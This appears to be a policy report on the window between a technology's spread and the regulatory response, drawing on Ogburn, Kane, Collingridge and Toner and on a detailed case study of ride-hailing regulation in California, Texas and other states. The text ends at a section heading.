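# The gap between the spread of new capabilities and the institutional response, and what small groups gain in it

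## What a window is and how to date it

A new technology usually comes into use before anyone has written rules for it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Ride-hailing, cryptocurrency and political advertising on social media spread this way, and AI may be doing so now. While the rules are missing, people with few resources can sometimes do things that would otherwise require a licence, a lawyer or a large budget.

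Estimates of how long a window lasts can differ by decades for the same technology, mostly because people define the window's start and end differently.

Capability diffusion means the spread of a technical ability from its first holders to people with little money, staff or expertise. Economists use "diffusion" more broadly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, followed 31 technologies across 139 countries and estimated that the lag before a country adopts a technology fell from 50 years for those dating from before 1950 to 15 years for those dating from after 2000. But a country's largest firms can adopt a technology long before anyone else there does, so these figures show that diffusion has sped up but not when a person with a laptop and some savings could use the technology.

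Falling costs explain much of the spread of AI capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper calls this the access effect. The same improvements in chips and algorithms also let the biggest spenders train better models, so a small group typically gets a capability after the leaders have moved on to the next one. The group may not have to train a model at all, since it can rent one over the internet or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run.

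A small group is a person or team that lacks a large organisation's staff, capital and legal standing when it enters, though some later become very large. An institutional response is any action by lawmakers, regulators, courts or private gatekeepers (such as app stores or advertising platforms) that limits, licenses or absorbs the new practice. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, adaptation, for anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability that has already spread. A stockpile of protective masks would count as adaptation to the risk of engineered viruses, but not as an institutional response, because it wouldn't limit, license or absorb the use of the technology.

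The window, then, is the time during which small groups can use a capability and no limit on it is in force.

### Five dates

Five dates are enough to describe most cases. The right-hand column of the table follows a hypothetical case, a desktop machine that grinds prescription lenses.

| Date | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | Someone shows in public that the thing works | January 2010: a university laboratory grinds a pair of lenses |
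| Use by small groups | People with little money or expertise can do it too | January 2013: a kit goes on sale for the price of a laptop |
| Official recognition | An authority names the practice in a warning, report or draft | January 2014: the health ministry issues a warning |
| Binding rule | A law or regulation that covers the practice takes effect | January 2015: lens grinders need a licence |
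| Enforcement | Someone with the power to stop the practice uses it | January 2017: inspectors close an unlicensed workshop |

A journalist who counts from the kit to the licensing law will report a gap of two years, while a historian who counts from the laboratory to the inspectors will report seven, though both have their dates right. By the definition above, the window lasted four years, from January 2013 to January 2017. It opened with the kit because no small workshop could grind lenses this way before then, and it closed with the inspectors because nobody applied the law for its first two years.

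The window ends at enforcement because the groups that gain most from it are often not cautious, and they can carry on while a rule goes unenforced. This choice of end date is open to dispute, since cautious people obey a law from the day it takes effect. For them, the window in the example closed in 2015.

The lag in real histories varies just as much with the chosen endpoint. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag for aviation at 23 years to the first federal regulation in the United States and 55 to a dedicated agency. For nuclear power, it is 4 years to the first regulation and 33 to an independent safety regulator. The choice of endpoint can therefore support a claim that AI rules are arriving unusually fast or unusually slowly.

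Dividing a delay into stages is an old idea. Milton Friedman, quoted in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), split the delay in economic policy into three stages: the time before anyone recognises a need for action, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects. *Exploring known unknowns* uses three dates for AI (capability, first official recognition, binding rule) and calls the time between recognition and rule the "response lag". In this report, response lag means the whole time from first public demonstration to an enforced limit. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* also measures up to enforcement, but it stops counting when an authority becomes able to act, which may be well before it acts. These schemes measure how late institutions are, but none includes the date when small groups could first use a capability. Without that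 date, we cannot tell how much of the delay was useful to them.

Often the last date doesn't exist yet. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that it hadn't ended when observation stopped, so only its minimum duration is known. Of the 90 AI safety failures on Failure First's list, 81 had no enforcement date. The list reflects one project's judgement of what to include, but the problem is general. An average over the cases that have ended leaves out the long ones that haven't, and so makes institutions look faster than they are.

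### The arithmetic

The following arithmetic is this report's own. Let L be the response lag, from first public demonstration to an enforced limit. Let D be the diffusion delay, from the same demonstration until small groups can use the capability. Then

window = L − D

Access is worth little by itself, though. A group still has to build a product, find customers or gather a following. Call the time this takes the build-up time, B. What remains is the time in which the group can actually profit:

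usable window = L − D − B

Suppose institutions take 30 months to enforce a limit, the capability reaches small groups after 8 months, and a typical group needs another 12 months to put it to use. The window is 30 − 8 = 22 months, and the usable window is 22 − 12 = 10 months. If the technology spreads faster and is easier to work with, so that it reaches groups after 4 months and they need only 3 more to use it, the window grows slightly, to 26 months, but the usable window more than doubles, to 23.

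Institutions are no slower in the second case than in the first. Of the 13 extra months, 9 come from the shorter build-up and 4 from faster diffusion. To bring the usable window back down to 10 months, institutions would have to act within 17 months instead of 30. So AI can widen the opportunity for small groups even if regulators are getting quicker. The change in the window depends on how L changes relative to D and B together.

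A formal model of AI release shows why D and B should be kept separate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) dates access from when a particular actor can use an adequate substitute for a particular capability. A model might be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but no help with breaking into a network unaided. The date also depends on the actor. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers shut out of a restricted model need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and scattered defenders need about 1.43 years. These values are assumed, not measured, but they illustrate why a technology has no single D. An extension of the model adds a delay between a model's public release and its effective use. Some steps in that delay can run in parallel and together take as long as the slowest one, while steps that must happen in sequence add up. The same is true of B. A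 founder can look for customers while the product is still half-built, but can't collect payments before opening an account.

Build-up can also take far longer than people expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David on electricity, which produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. His finding is about whole economies. A small group with no old factory to rebuild may move much faster, which is one reason it can sometimes beat a large one to the same opportunity.

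In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare. She notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Her buffer is roughly the diffusion delay, D, except that good forecasting can start it before the capability exists. In the subtraction, keeping a model private for six more months shortens the window as much as enforcing a rule six months sooner.

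The subtraction treats L, D and B as independent, and they probably aren't. A technology that reaches millions of people in weeks gets noticed, so a regulator may act sooner. If so, L falls somewhat when D falls, and the 23 months in the second example is an overestimate.

The window can also be negative. With L = 6 and D = 8 it is minus two months, which means institutions were enforcing a limit two months before small groups could have used the capability, so there was no window. This often happens in medicine, because regulators require approval before sale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Only part of that wait is regulatory, but that part is enough to keep two people with a good model from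 opening for business.

The usable window can be negative even when small groups have a period of free use. If L is 18 months, D is 8 and B is 12, small groups get ten months of free use, but the limit arrives two months before a typical group would have any results. Early recognition does not always prevent a window. The European Commission published its first draft of the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, so *Exploring known unknowns* gives the European Union a negative recognition lag for ChatGPT. But that draft had no provisions for general-purpose models and was not binding, and the window still opened.

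### How a window closes

A window can close in four ways: an authority enforces an existing law, a legislature passes a new one, private gatekeepers tighten their terms, or large incumbents copy the practice.

Institutions can often respond fastest by using existing law. Italy's data protection authority was able to block ChatGPT within about 120 days of its launch because the EU's general privacy law already gave it the power. In a case like this, the binding rule comes before the first demonstration, so the five dates don't always fall in the order of the table. Usually, then, a law that might have applied already existed during the window, but nobody had yet tried to apply it.

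New legislation takes longer, and it isn't always meant to stop a practice. The American aviation industry lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because it believed flying couldn't reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Even a law that licenses a practice closes the window, because newcomers have to meet a standard that the pioneers never faced.

Private gatekeepers can act without waiting for either. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who offers a model only through its own servers controls each use, and can charge for it or add safeguards later. A developer who publishes the parameters permanently gives up that control, so this way of closing a window is largely missing for open-weight models.

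Copying by incumbents differs from the other three ways a window closes because nobody forbids anything. The small group may carry on as before, but it no longer has an advantage. For example, *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* (Gibson and McAllister, 2015) describes a cycle in party politics on the web. Minor parties gained ground online in the mid-1990s, major parties invested and dominated by the early 2000s, and social media then gave the minor parties another opening from about 2005. No regulator was involved in this cycle, so a count of enforcement dates would miss the closure. Its date should instead be the point at which the incumbents have caught up. Where several of the four closures happen, the window ends when the first takes effect.

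### What a small group can take from it

A small group can gain money, an audience, votes, a change in the law or a lasting market position. These gains are hard to compare, and some last longer than others after the window closes.

Money is the simplest gain, because a group can usually keep what it has earned unless a court orders it to pay some back. An audience is less secure, particularly on someone else's platform, and it doesn't automatically turn into votes. Gibson and McAllister report that both personal websites and social media won votes for Australian candidates, but they also cite research from British Columbia in which fringe parties did about as well before the internet as after it. Small parties that have turned attention into votes have tended to win modest shares. Iceland's Pirate Party took 5 per cent in 2013, then the best national result for any pirate party.

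A changed law can outlast the other gains, since it turns a temporary lack of enforcement into permanent permission. But the permission usually covers later entrants too, so the group that fought for it may share the benefit with competitors who spent nothing.

A lasting market position is probably the largest gain and the one that pioneers most often miss. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, asks why innovators often lose out to imitators. Apple's iPod was not the first MP3 player, and Pfizer entered the cholesterol drug market late but still overtook Merck, one of the pioneers. Intel, however, invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later. Teece argues that a pioneer keeps its gains if the innovation is hard to copy, or if the pioneer keeps improving it and controls what customers need alongside it, such as software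 or a distribution network. Digital businesses tend to be easy to copy and poorly protected by patents, and small groups usually start without a distribution network.

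## Why institutions respond late and who can profit

How much of its gains a pioneer can keep depends partly on how long institutions take to respond. Scholars have been trying to explain that delay for at least a century. They mostly agree that institutions respond late, but disagree about whether the delay is growing and who benefits from it.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the theory of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material culture, such as machines and factories, from the customs and laws through which people adjust to it. Inventions usually change material culture first, and the customs and laws catch up later. In the meantime, people live under rules that suited earlier conditions.

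Ogburn's main example was compensation for injured workers in the United States. When most people worked on farms or in small workshops, accidents were few, and Ogburn thought the courts handled them tolerably well by looking for the person at fault. Then railways and factories made accidents common. By his rough estimate, industrial accidents killed about 3,500 men in 1870. Yet the courts let employers avoid paying if they could show that the worker had accepted the risk in taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's carelessness. No state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by the start of 1922. Ogburn dated the need for these laws to between 1850 and 1870 and their general adoption to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years.

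Some of his explanations are mundane, such as that most state legislatures met only every two years. Others concern power: injured workers needed the change, but the whole society had to make it, including people who would pay and get nothing back. People also grow attached to old institutions. Sometimes nobody has yet thought of a better rule, but this can't explain the American delay, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884.

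Causes like these should produce long windows. Ogburn also believed that inventions were accumulating faster and faster, in which case unresolved lags would pile up. But his example gives small groups little reason for optimism, because the delay mainly benefited employers, including railways that were among the largest organisations in the country. Those who do well under the old rule can profit from a long lag, and they are often already rich.

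The weak point of the theory is the starting date. Ogburn admitted that it was hard to say when accidents had become numerous enough to require a new law. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, argues that cultural lag survived criticism of its subjectivity because it looked like objective measurement while letting social scientists take sides. Counting from a first public demonstration avoids having to judge when a law was needed, but the resulting number can't be used to determine whether the institutions were too slow.

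### The pacing problem

The pacing problem, which Gary Marchant and co-authors set out at length in 2011, is a narrower claim about technology and law. In a 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Adam Thierer quotes Larry Downes's version: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer gives three causes: inventors can combine existing technologies into new ones, people quickly come to expect the new tools, and governments have become worse at adapting.

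This doesn't obviously make any particular window longer, since a legislature can ban one practice without matching the growth of computing power. The claim may make the most sense as a description of a queue. Suppose regulators can deal with ten new practices a year and twelve arrive. After five years they have a backlog of ten, so a practice that arrives then waits an extra year. If regulators take the largest or most harmful practices first, small operators whom few people complain about will go unregulated longest. On this reading, the pacing problem benefits small groups as long as they stay small.

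But the queue grows only if regulators can't speed up. Thierer accepts the pacing problem but rejects the idea that technology always escapes control. He cites economist Tyler Cowen's argument that modern transport and communications greatly helped governments expand in the twentieth century. In *Closing the “RegLag” Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Bagby and Packin propose that agencies use monitoring software to spot new activities sooner, though they expect it to be expensive and to provoke opposition.

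Bagby and Packin also doubt that technology is the main cause. They argue that regulators are late because they struggle to define what is wrong with a new activity, meet political resistance, compete with other agencies, or lack legal authority or expertise. Most of these obstacles would exist even if technology stood still. If they account for most of the delay, faster AI progress need not lengthen it much, although small groups might still accomplish more during the same delay.

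Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, and others raise a more basic objection, that some existing law usually applies to a new technology from the start. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and a body of court cases. Anyone who uses the passage of an "AI law" to date the close of the window will therefore get the date wrong.

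This is right, and it explains how Italy could block ChatGPT within months, but a law can also apply for decades without stopping much. The law of negligence covered industrial accidents throughout Ogburn's lag, but in one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Most injured workers didn't have the money and time to go to court. Existing law seems most likely to close a window quickly when the people it protects have the money and time to use it, or when an agency with clear powers will act for them.

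### The regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane studied how firms get round rules in banking, which is heavily regulated. In what he called the regulatory dialectic, regulators impose a rule, firms find a way to avoid it, and regulators respond with another rule, which firms also avoid. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane 2013) distinguishes evasion, which breaks a rule, from avoidance, which keeps to the rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

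One of Kane's examples concerns deposit insurance. The US government insures a bank customer's deposits only up to a limit. A firm called Promontory ran a network through which banks swapped the amounts above the limit, so that each piece fell below the limit at another bank. A single depositor could get up to $50 million of cover this way, and more than 3,000 institutions joined. Promontory collected the fees while the public insurer bore the cost of the extra cover. Kane concluded that high volume creates the equivalent of a "squatters right", because authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation once many people use it.

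If Kane is right, new windows will keep opening, because each new rule contains another loophole. Firms avoid rules quickly, while regulators usually take a long time to write new ones, and the length of each window depends on this difference in speed. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), Kane argued that the difference grows when the environment changes faster and becomes less predictable, because firms then respond sooner and regulators respond later.

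Kane's hypothesis implies that faster diffusion could come with a longer response lag, which would widen the window from both ends. But he developed it to explain American deposit-taking institutions in the 1960s and 1970s, and bankers know their regulators well and have strong reasons to study the rules. The hypothesis may apply less to founders who have never met a regulator.

The people who gain in Kane's account are mostly insiders. Promontory's founders included a former Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, and a former governor of the Federal Reserve. Kane also argues that size, complexity and political influence help a bank's managers delay punishment and use the delay to weaken the rules. A large firm can therefore extend the time it has to profit before regulators respond, which a small group typically can't do.

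Newcomers can also end up in a gap without looking for one. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, by Biber, Light and colleagues, describes cases from the Model T to Airbnb in which a new business did not fit the existing rules for its industry. Some entrepreneurs deliberately exploited loopholes. Others had business models that nobody had foreseen, or that solved the problem the rules were meant to address in a different way. Biber and colleagues recommend that, by default, regulators favour neither incumbents nor innovators. A regulator who followed this advice would remove the newcomer's legal advantage but let the newcomer stay in business.

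### The dilemma of control and the case for waiting

Kane's squatters' right is an example of a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, authorities could control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses have come to depend on it. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," in a passage that Technology Liberation Front reproduces.

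On this view, a window lasts at least until the harm becomes visible. Authorities can then easily stop a practice that is still marginal, but a popular one will probably survive in some form, perhaps under licence. The dilemma therefore favours groups that grow quickly before anyone understands the consequences. A group that finds a clever use for a technology but stays small has little protection once a regulator takes an interest.

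Many scholars conclude that governments should intervene early. Thierer complains that these scholars rarely specify what the early rules should contain, which is to be expected if Collingridge was right that people know very little at that stage.

Rinehart draws the opposite conclusion, using the idea of a real option from finance. If a company can invest now or later, the right to wait until it knows more is valuable. A regulator has a similar option and gives it up by passing a rule today, so the rule's immediate net benefits must be large enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

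Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new practice is equally likely to prove harmful or harmless. A rule adopted today has a value of 60 if the practice is harmful and minus 40 if it is harmless, because the rule then blocks something useful. Acting today is therefore worth half of 60 minus half of 40, or 10. If regulators instead wait a year, they learn whether the practice is harmful and adopt the rule only if it is. The year of unprevented harm reduces the rule's value from 60 to 50, but regulators avoid blocking a harmless practice. Waiting is therefore worth half of 50, or 25.

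The calculation assumes that regulators can still act after a year. If the chance of that is p, waiting is worth 25p, and it beats acting today only if p is above 0.4. Collingridge and Kane both give reasons to think that p falls as a practice spreads, which is the best reply to Rinehart. The option to regulate later is worth little if the people it might be used against can remove it, and they have a strong incentive to try.

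The advantage of waiting also depends on how hard it is to repeal a bad rule. If regulators could drop a mistaken rule after a year, reducing the loss from 40 to 10, acting today would be worth 25 (half of 60 minus half of 10), the same as waiting with no risk of losing control. A rule that expires automatically comes close to being this easy to repeal. So Rinehart's argument is strongest against permanent rules for practices that spread slowly, and weakest where a temporary rule is feasible and the practice is spreading fast.

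Institutional delay also has drawbacks for small groups. Rinehart points out that uncertainty about future rules harms companies, and suggests this is one reason Meta supports federal legislation on children's apps, since complying with one federal law is easier than dealing with many state laws and lawsuits. A large company may prefer a clear rule to no rule, while a small group may prefer to operate without one, but only if it can tolerate not knowing when a rule will come.

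### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Some founders set out to make their business hard to ban. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase to mean running a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Companies have always lobbied, but mostly to protect businesses that were already legal, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur may start with one that isn't. Uber is the most famous example.

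The strategy typically begins in a legal grey area. The company argues that legislators can't have meant to cover a business that didn't exist when they wrote the law, and it starts trading without asking permission. It then tries to grow "too big to ban", often by selling at a loss or spending heavily on advertising. If officials try to stop it, the company asks its users to complain. Like other companies, it also hires lobbyists.

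Airbnb's 2015 campaign against Proposition F in San Francisco shows how these factors work together. The measure would have tightened restrictions on short-term rentals. Airbnb spent $8.4 million on the campaign, in which more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on about 285,000 doors. Television stations aired more than 120 minutes of advertising against the measure for every minute in favour. Many of the advertisements featured hosts who needed the rent to support elderly parents or pay for childcare. Voters rejected the measure by ten percentage points.

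For this to work, a company has to be able to add users quickly and cheaply, as a software platform can but an advertising agency can't. Barry and Pollman say it must also be "connected", meaning that it can reach its users and get them to act, not that its founders know politicians. A company that knows where its users live can direct their complaints to the right legislator. It helps to have both rich users, since American policy responds most to high earners, and poorer ones, since their stories win sympathy. In the version published in 2017, they conclude that well-funded, scalable, highly connected startups with mass appeal have the advantage.

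Most small groups fail at least one of these conditions, usually because they lack the money. DraftKings and FanDuel, two fantasy sports companies, each spent more than $100 million on television advertising before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop taking entries. Even a lot of money isn't always enough. A group called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a losing ballot initiative that would have legalised marijuana and given its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use.

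Still, regulatory entrepreneurs don't have to start out rich. In the 2011–12 election cycle, American car dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates, while Tesla, which wanted to sell cars without dealers, gave $500. A few years later Tesla was spending over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas alone, and by 2016 it was slowly winning most of its fights with the dealers. The important resource may be access to investors who will pay for growth before there is any profit. With such investors, a small group can become a large one before institutions respond. Without them, it has to pay the same fines and legal bills from its own savings.

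Penalties matter for the same reason. A funded company may treat a civil fine as a business expense, but it can't treat a prison sentence that way. Barry and Pollman report that mobile payment companies were more careful in states where running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony.

The strategy also works much better against politicians than against judges. Napster, the file-sharing service, was popular and easy to join, and the record industry's lawsuit made it more popular. It still lost in federal court and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court and also went bankrupt. The objection that existing law already applies is strong in these cases. Copyright was a national law, and copyright owners were organised and rich enough to enforce it. Newcomers have a better chance against state and local rules, because they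 can begin in a friendly city and don't need to win everywhere.

Barry and Pollman built their theory largely from companies that were already famous, most of them successful. Their cases show how a small company can win, but not how often. They also offer little evidence about businesses that profit by staying too small to notice. A two-person business that never attracts a complaint can trade for years without changing any law, though it will probably have no influence over the rule that eventually closes it down.

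### The adaptation buffer

AI adds a complication because, as Toner explains, training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive even as the cost of matching any given level of performance falls. Bernardi and colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

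A government worried about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, therefore has more and more people to watch. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they'd have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to deny access indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective.

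The alternative is to use the time before the capability spreads. The leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do, so defenders can train the operators of power and water systems or screen orders for synthetic DNA. They can also use the best models while attackers have only weaker ones. But this head start is limited, because costs keep falling whether or not anyone uses the time. Toner proposes lengthening it with delayed releases and better forecasts. In 2025 she thought this period had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

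Toner acknowledges several ways the plan could fail. Several threats might arrive together, or the defences might take too long to build. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer.

During the buffer, developers and whoever they choose to give access have the advantage. Small groups get their chance to use the capability when the buffer ends. If defenders have used the time well, the capability may then achieve less than it would have a year earlier, even though nobody has banned it.

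Bernardi and colleagues sort such preparations by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage after one has succeeded. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can hide its staff's contact details, which is avoidance, or train them to recognise such emails, which is defence. It can also keep some misleading documents on its servers so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less, which is remedy.

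Of these measures, only some forms of avoidance, such as a credible threat of prosecution, would close a window. A well-trained workforce makes the emails unprofitable but no harder to send. So a short window that nobody has prepared for may do far more harm than a long one that people have prepared for. A group's gains also depend on more than the window's length. Bernardi and colleagues list rerunning an election as a remedy for AI-driven manipulation in extreme cases, and a rerun could take away votes that a group had already won.

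### What theory cannot settle

None of these theories predicts how many months an institution will take to respond. Ogburn's lag of half a century and Italy's much faster response to ChatGPT both fit the claim that institutions respond after a technology arrives, so that claim rules out very little.

The most important disagreement is over whether regulators respond faster or slower when technology speeds up. Kane expects them to become slower, but a practice that spreads faster also gives them more reason to act. Both effects could be real, and only cases with known dates can show which is larger. Those cases would have to include slow technologies as well as fast ones, and practices that regulators stopped early as well as those that became famous.

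It is equally hard to tell from theory how many small groups profit. Toner and Kane both omit build-up time, and Barry and Pollman treat fast growth as a condition of success without estimating how many companies achieve it. An estimate would require a list of everyone who entered a given window, including those who went broke or gave up, and what each earned.

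## Ride-hailing: what the case documents show

Nobody has a complete list of the companies that tried to sell rides through phone apps in the early 2010s. But regulators named many of them in orders and fines, and the laws, court rulings and lobbying registers that followed are all dated. These records make the delay in the institutional response easier to measure for ride-hailing than for most new capabilities, at least in places where someone complained.

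### California, 2010 to 2013

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, an app for summoning a black car with a professional driver. By late October the city's transport agency and the state's Public Utilities Commission had ordered it to stop. A customer, @mikerowan, started a petition against the order, *Let UberCab be Uber*, urging other technologists not to let officials bully the company. Uber dropped the "Cab" and carried on, claiming existing rules did not apply to its business, according to Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018).

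The bigger break with existing law came in mid-2012, when Sidecar and Lyft began connecting passengers with ordinary people driving their own cars. Both were startups, so the diffusion delay was roughly zero. Uber used only licensed drivers until 2013, when it added private cars through its cheaper service, UberX.

The state commission, known as the CPUC, reacted within months. On 14 November 2012 the CPUC (2012) announced fines of $20,000 each for Lyft, Sidecar and Uber under an existing law about hired cars with drivers. Its complaints were mundane, such as that the companies had no proof of liability insurance on file and had not enrolled their drivers in drug testing. Five weeks later the commission began work on new rules, and in 2013 it signed agreements that let all three companies operate in the meantime.

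Uber told the commission that it was not a passenger carrier, and Sidecar called itself a technology platform. Luxor Cab, a taxi company, replied that a new way of summoning a car did not change the nature of the business. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), adopted on 19 September, agreed with Luxor that the commission had jurisdiction, but it also created a new legal category for the newcomers, the "transportation network company". Each company had to get a state permit, insure its rides, train its drivers and check their criminal records, but the drivers did not need permits.

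Four of the five dates are therefore fairly clear. The first demonstration and the first use by small groups coincided in mid-2012, official recognition came that autumn, and the new binding rules came about 15 months after the first rides. Enforcement is harder to date. The fines of November 2012 came only about five months after the first rides, but the companies kept operating. The CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) imposed the first large penalty under the new rules, against an Uber subsidiary, in January 2016.

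Uber's fine for failing to report required data was $7.6 million. *The TNC Regulatory Landscape* (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, 2017) also cites Uber's own figure of $500 million a year in San Francisco trip revenue, so the fine equaled less than six days of trip revenue in that city. September 2013 still seems the best date for the end of the window, because from then on a newcomer needed a permit and insurance before carrying passengers.

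Permission from one authority did not bind the others. In April 2013, San Francisco's airport ordered six ride services to stop picking up and dropping off passengers there (Skift, 2013). Early that summer, Los Angeles sent similar orders to Uber, Sidecar and Lyft, although the state had authorised them (Auto Rental News, *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order*, 2013). A company that wanted to cover the whole country could expect hundreds of such disputes.

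### How state laws overrode the cities

In 2014 Colorado became the first state to pass a statute authorising ride-hailing services. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation* counted 48 states and Washington, DC with some legislation on them by June 2017. Many of these laws date from 2015. Xconomy's *Battle to Regulate Uber, Lyft Moves From City Halls to State Capitols*, written as they were being passed, found that they typically covered insurance, background checks, vehicle inspections and fare estimates. Some required less than the companies already did. For example, Arizona required $250,000 of liability cover with a passenger on board, when Uber was carrying $1 million. The companies also had setbacks. Several bills stalled that year, including in Texas and Florida, and Uber left Kansas over a law it considered too restrictive.

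The ride-hailing industry lobbied for state regulation because one state law could cancel all the city rules in that state. In most states the cities regulated taxis, and their rules were usually stricter than anything a state legislature was likely to write. Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *Uber State Interference*, count 41 states that took away some or all of the cities' power over ride-hailing. Mobility Lab reports a count of 40 from August 2017, with 33 states overriding local rules explicitly and seven more doing so in part.

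Many of the state laws included parts of a model ride-hailing law that the American Legislative Exchange Council began distributing in 2014. The council is a conservative group that circulates model laws among state legislators. Uber also wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio, according to emails that Borkholder and colleagues reviewed. In Florida, a senator's staff sent the company a draft that they called "our Uber language". In 2016 Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states, more than Amazon and Walmart combined.

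Borkholder and colleagues wrote for two organisations that campaign for workers, and chose to study states where the industry had been especially active. The emails and lobbying disclosures are good evidence of what the companies did, but weaker evidence that lobbying produced the laws, since legislators also had constituents who wanted to keep cheap rides.

While the bills were pending, the companies mostly kept driving and treated penalties as an expense. Pennsylvania's regulator sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million, under $30 per violation. In Philadelphia, officials ordered rides through the app to fine the drivers and impound their cars. Uber promised to cover the costs, and ten months later it had more than 12,000 drivers in the city, though the service was still illegal. In Miami-Dade County, drivers for the two companies received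 over $4 million in fines.

In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to help its drivers avoid enforcement officials. According to Mobility Lab, an Oregon bill that would have overridden Portland's rules failed because of the news. By July 2018 Oregon was the only state without a statewide ride-hailing law.

### Austin

Austin's city government regulated the companies and won a public vote on its rules, and the state overruled it a year later.

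| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| First public demonstration | Mid-2012: private-car rides begin in San Francisco |
| Use by small groups | March 2013: Sidecar offers free rides in Austin during the South by Southwest festival |
| Official recognition | 2014: the city council takes up the issue after UberX and Lyft launch illegally |
| Binding rule | Autumn 2014: a temporary ordinance permits the services. December 2015: a permanent one requires fingerprint checks of drivers |
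| Enforcement | May 2016: voters uphold the permanent ordinance, and Uber and Lyft leave |

If the temporary ordinance closed the window, the response lag was about 27 months and the diffusion delay about 9, which leaves a window of 18 months. If the window closed only when the companies left, it lasted about 38 months. The shorter figure is better for the practice as a whole, since drivers could work legally from autumn 2014. The longer one measures how long the companies avoided the rule they most disliked.

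They fought that rule hard. Uber singled out Ann Kitchen, who chaired the relevant council committee, by adding a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered passengers a horse and buggy. Tens of thousands of people signed an online petition. Uber and Lyft then spent $8.6 million, or about $200 for each vote they received, on a ballot measure to replace the ordinance, and lost. Airbnb had won a similar campaign in San Francisco six months earlier, so money and a friendly user base evidently don't guarantee a win.

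Uber and Lyft stopped service two days after the vote. Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting, including the non-profit RideAustin, took over much of the market. So for about a year, the strict rule helped small groups in Austin more than having no such rule had, because the largest competitors refused to comply.

In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed HB 100, which nullified the ride-hailing rules of 20 cities. It required only companies, not drivers, to have a permit. It also dropped Austin's fingerprint checks and its limit of 12 working hours in any 24. Uber and Lyft returned within days. Uber had 26 lobbyists working on the bill and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million, far less than the failed campaign to persuade Austin's voters had cost. State legislators were probably also easier to persuade. They knew less about taxis than city officials did, and the local groups that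 opposed the companies had weaker ties to them.

### Where the response held

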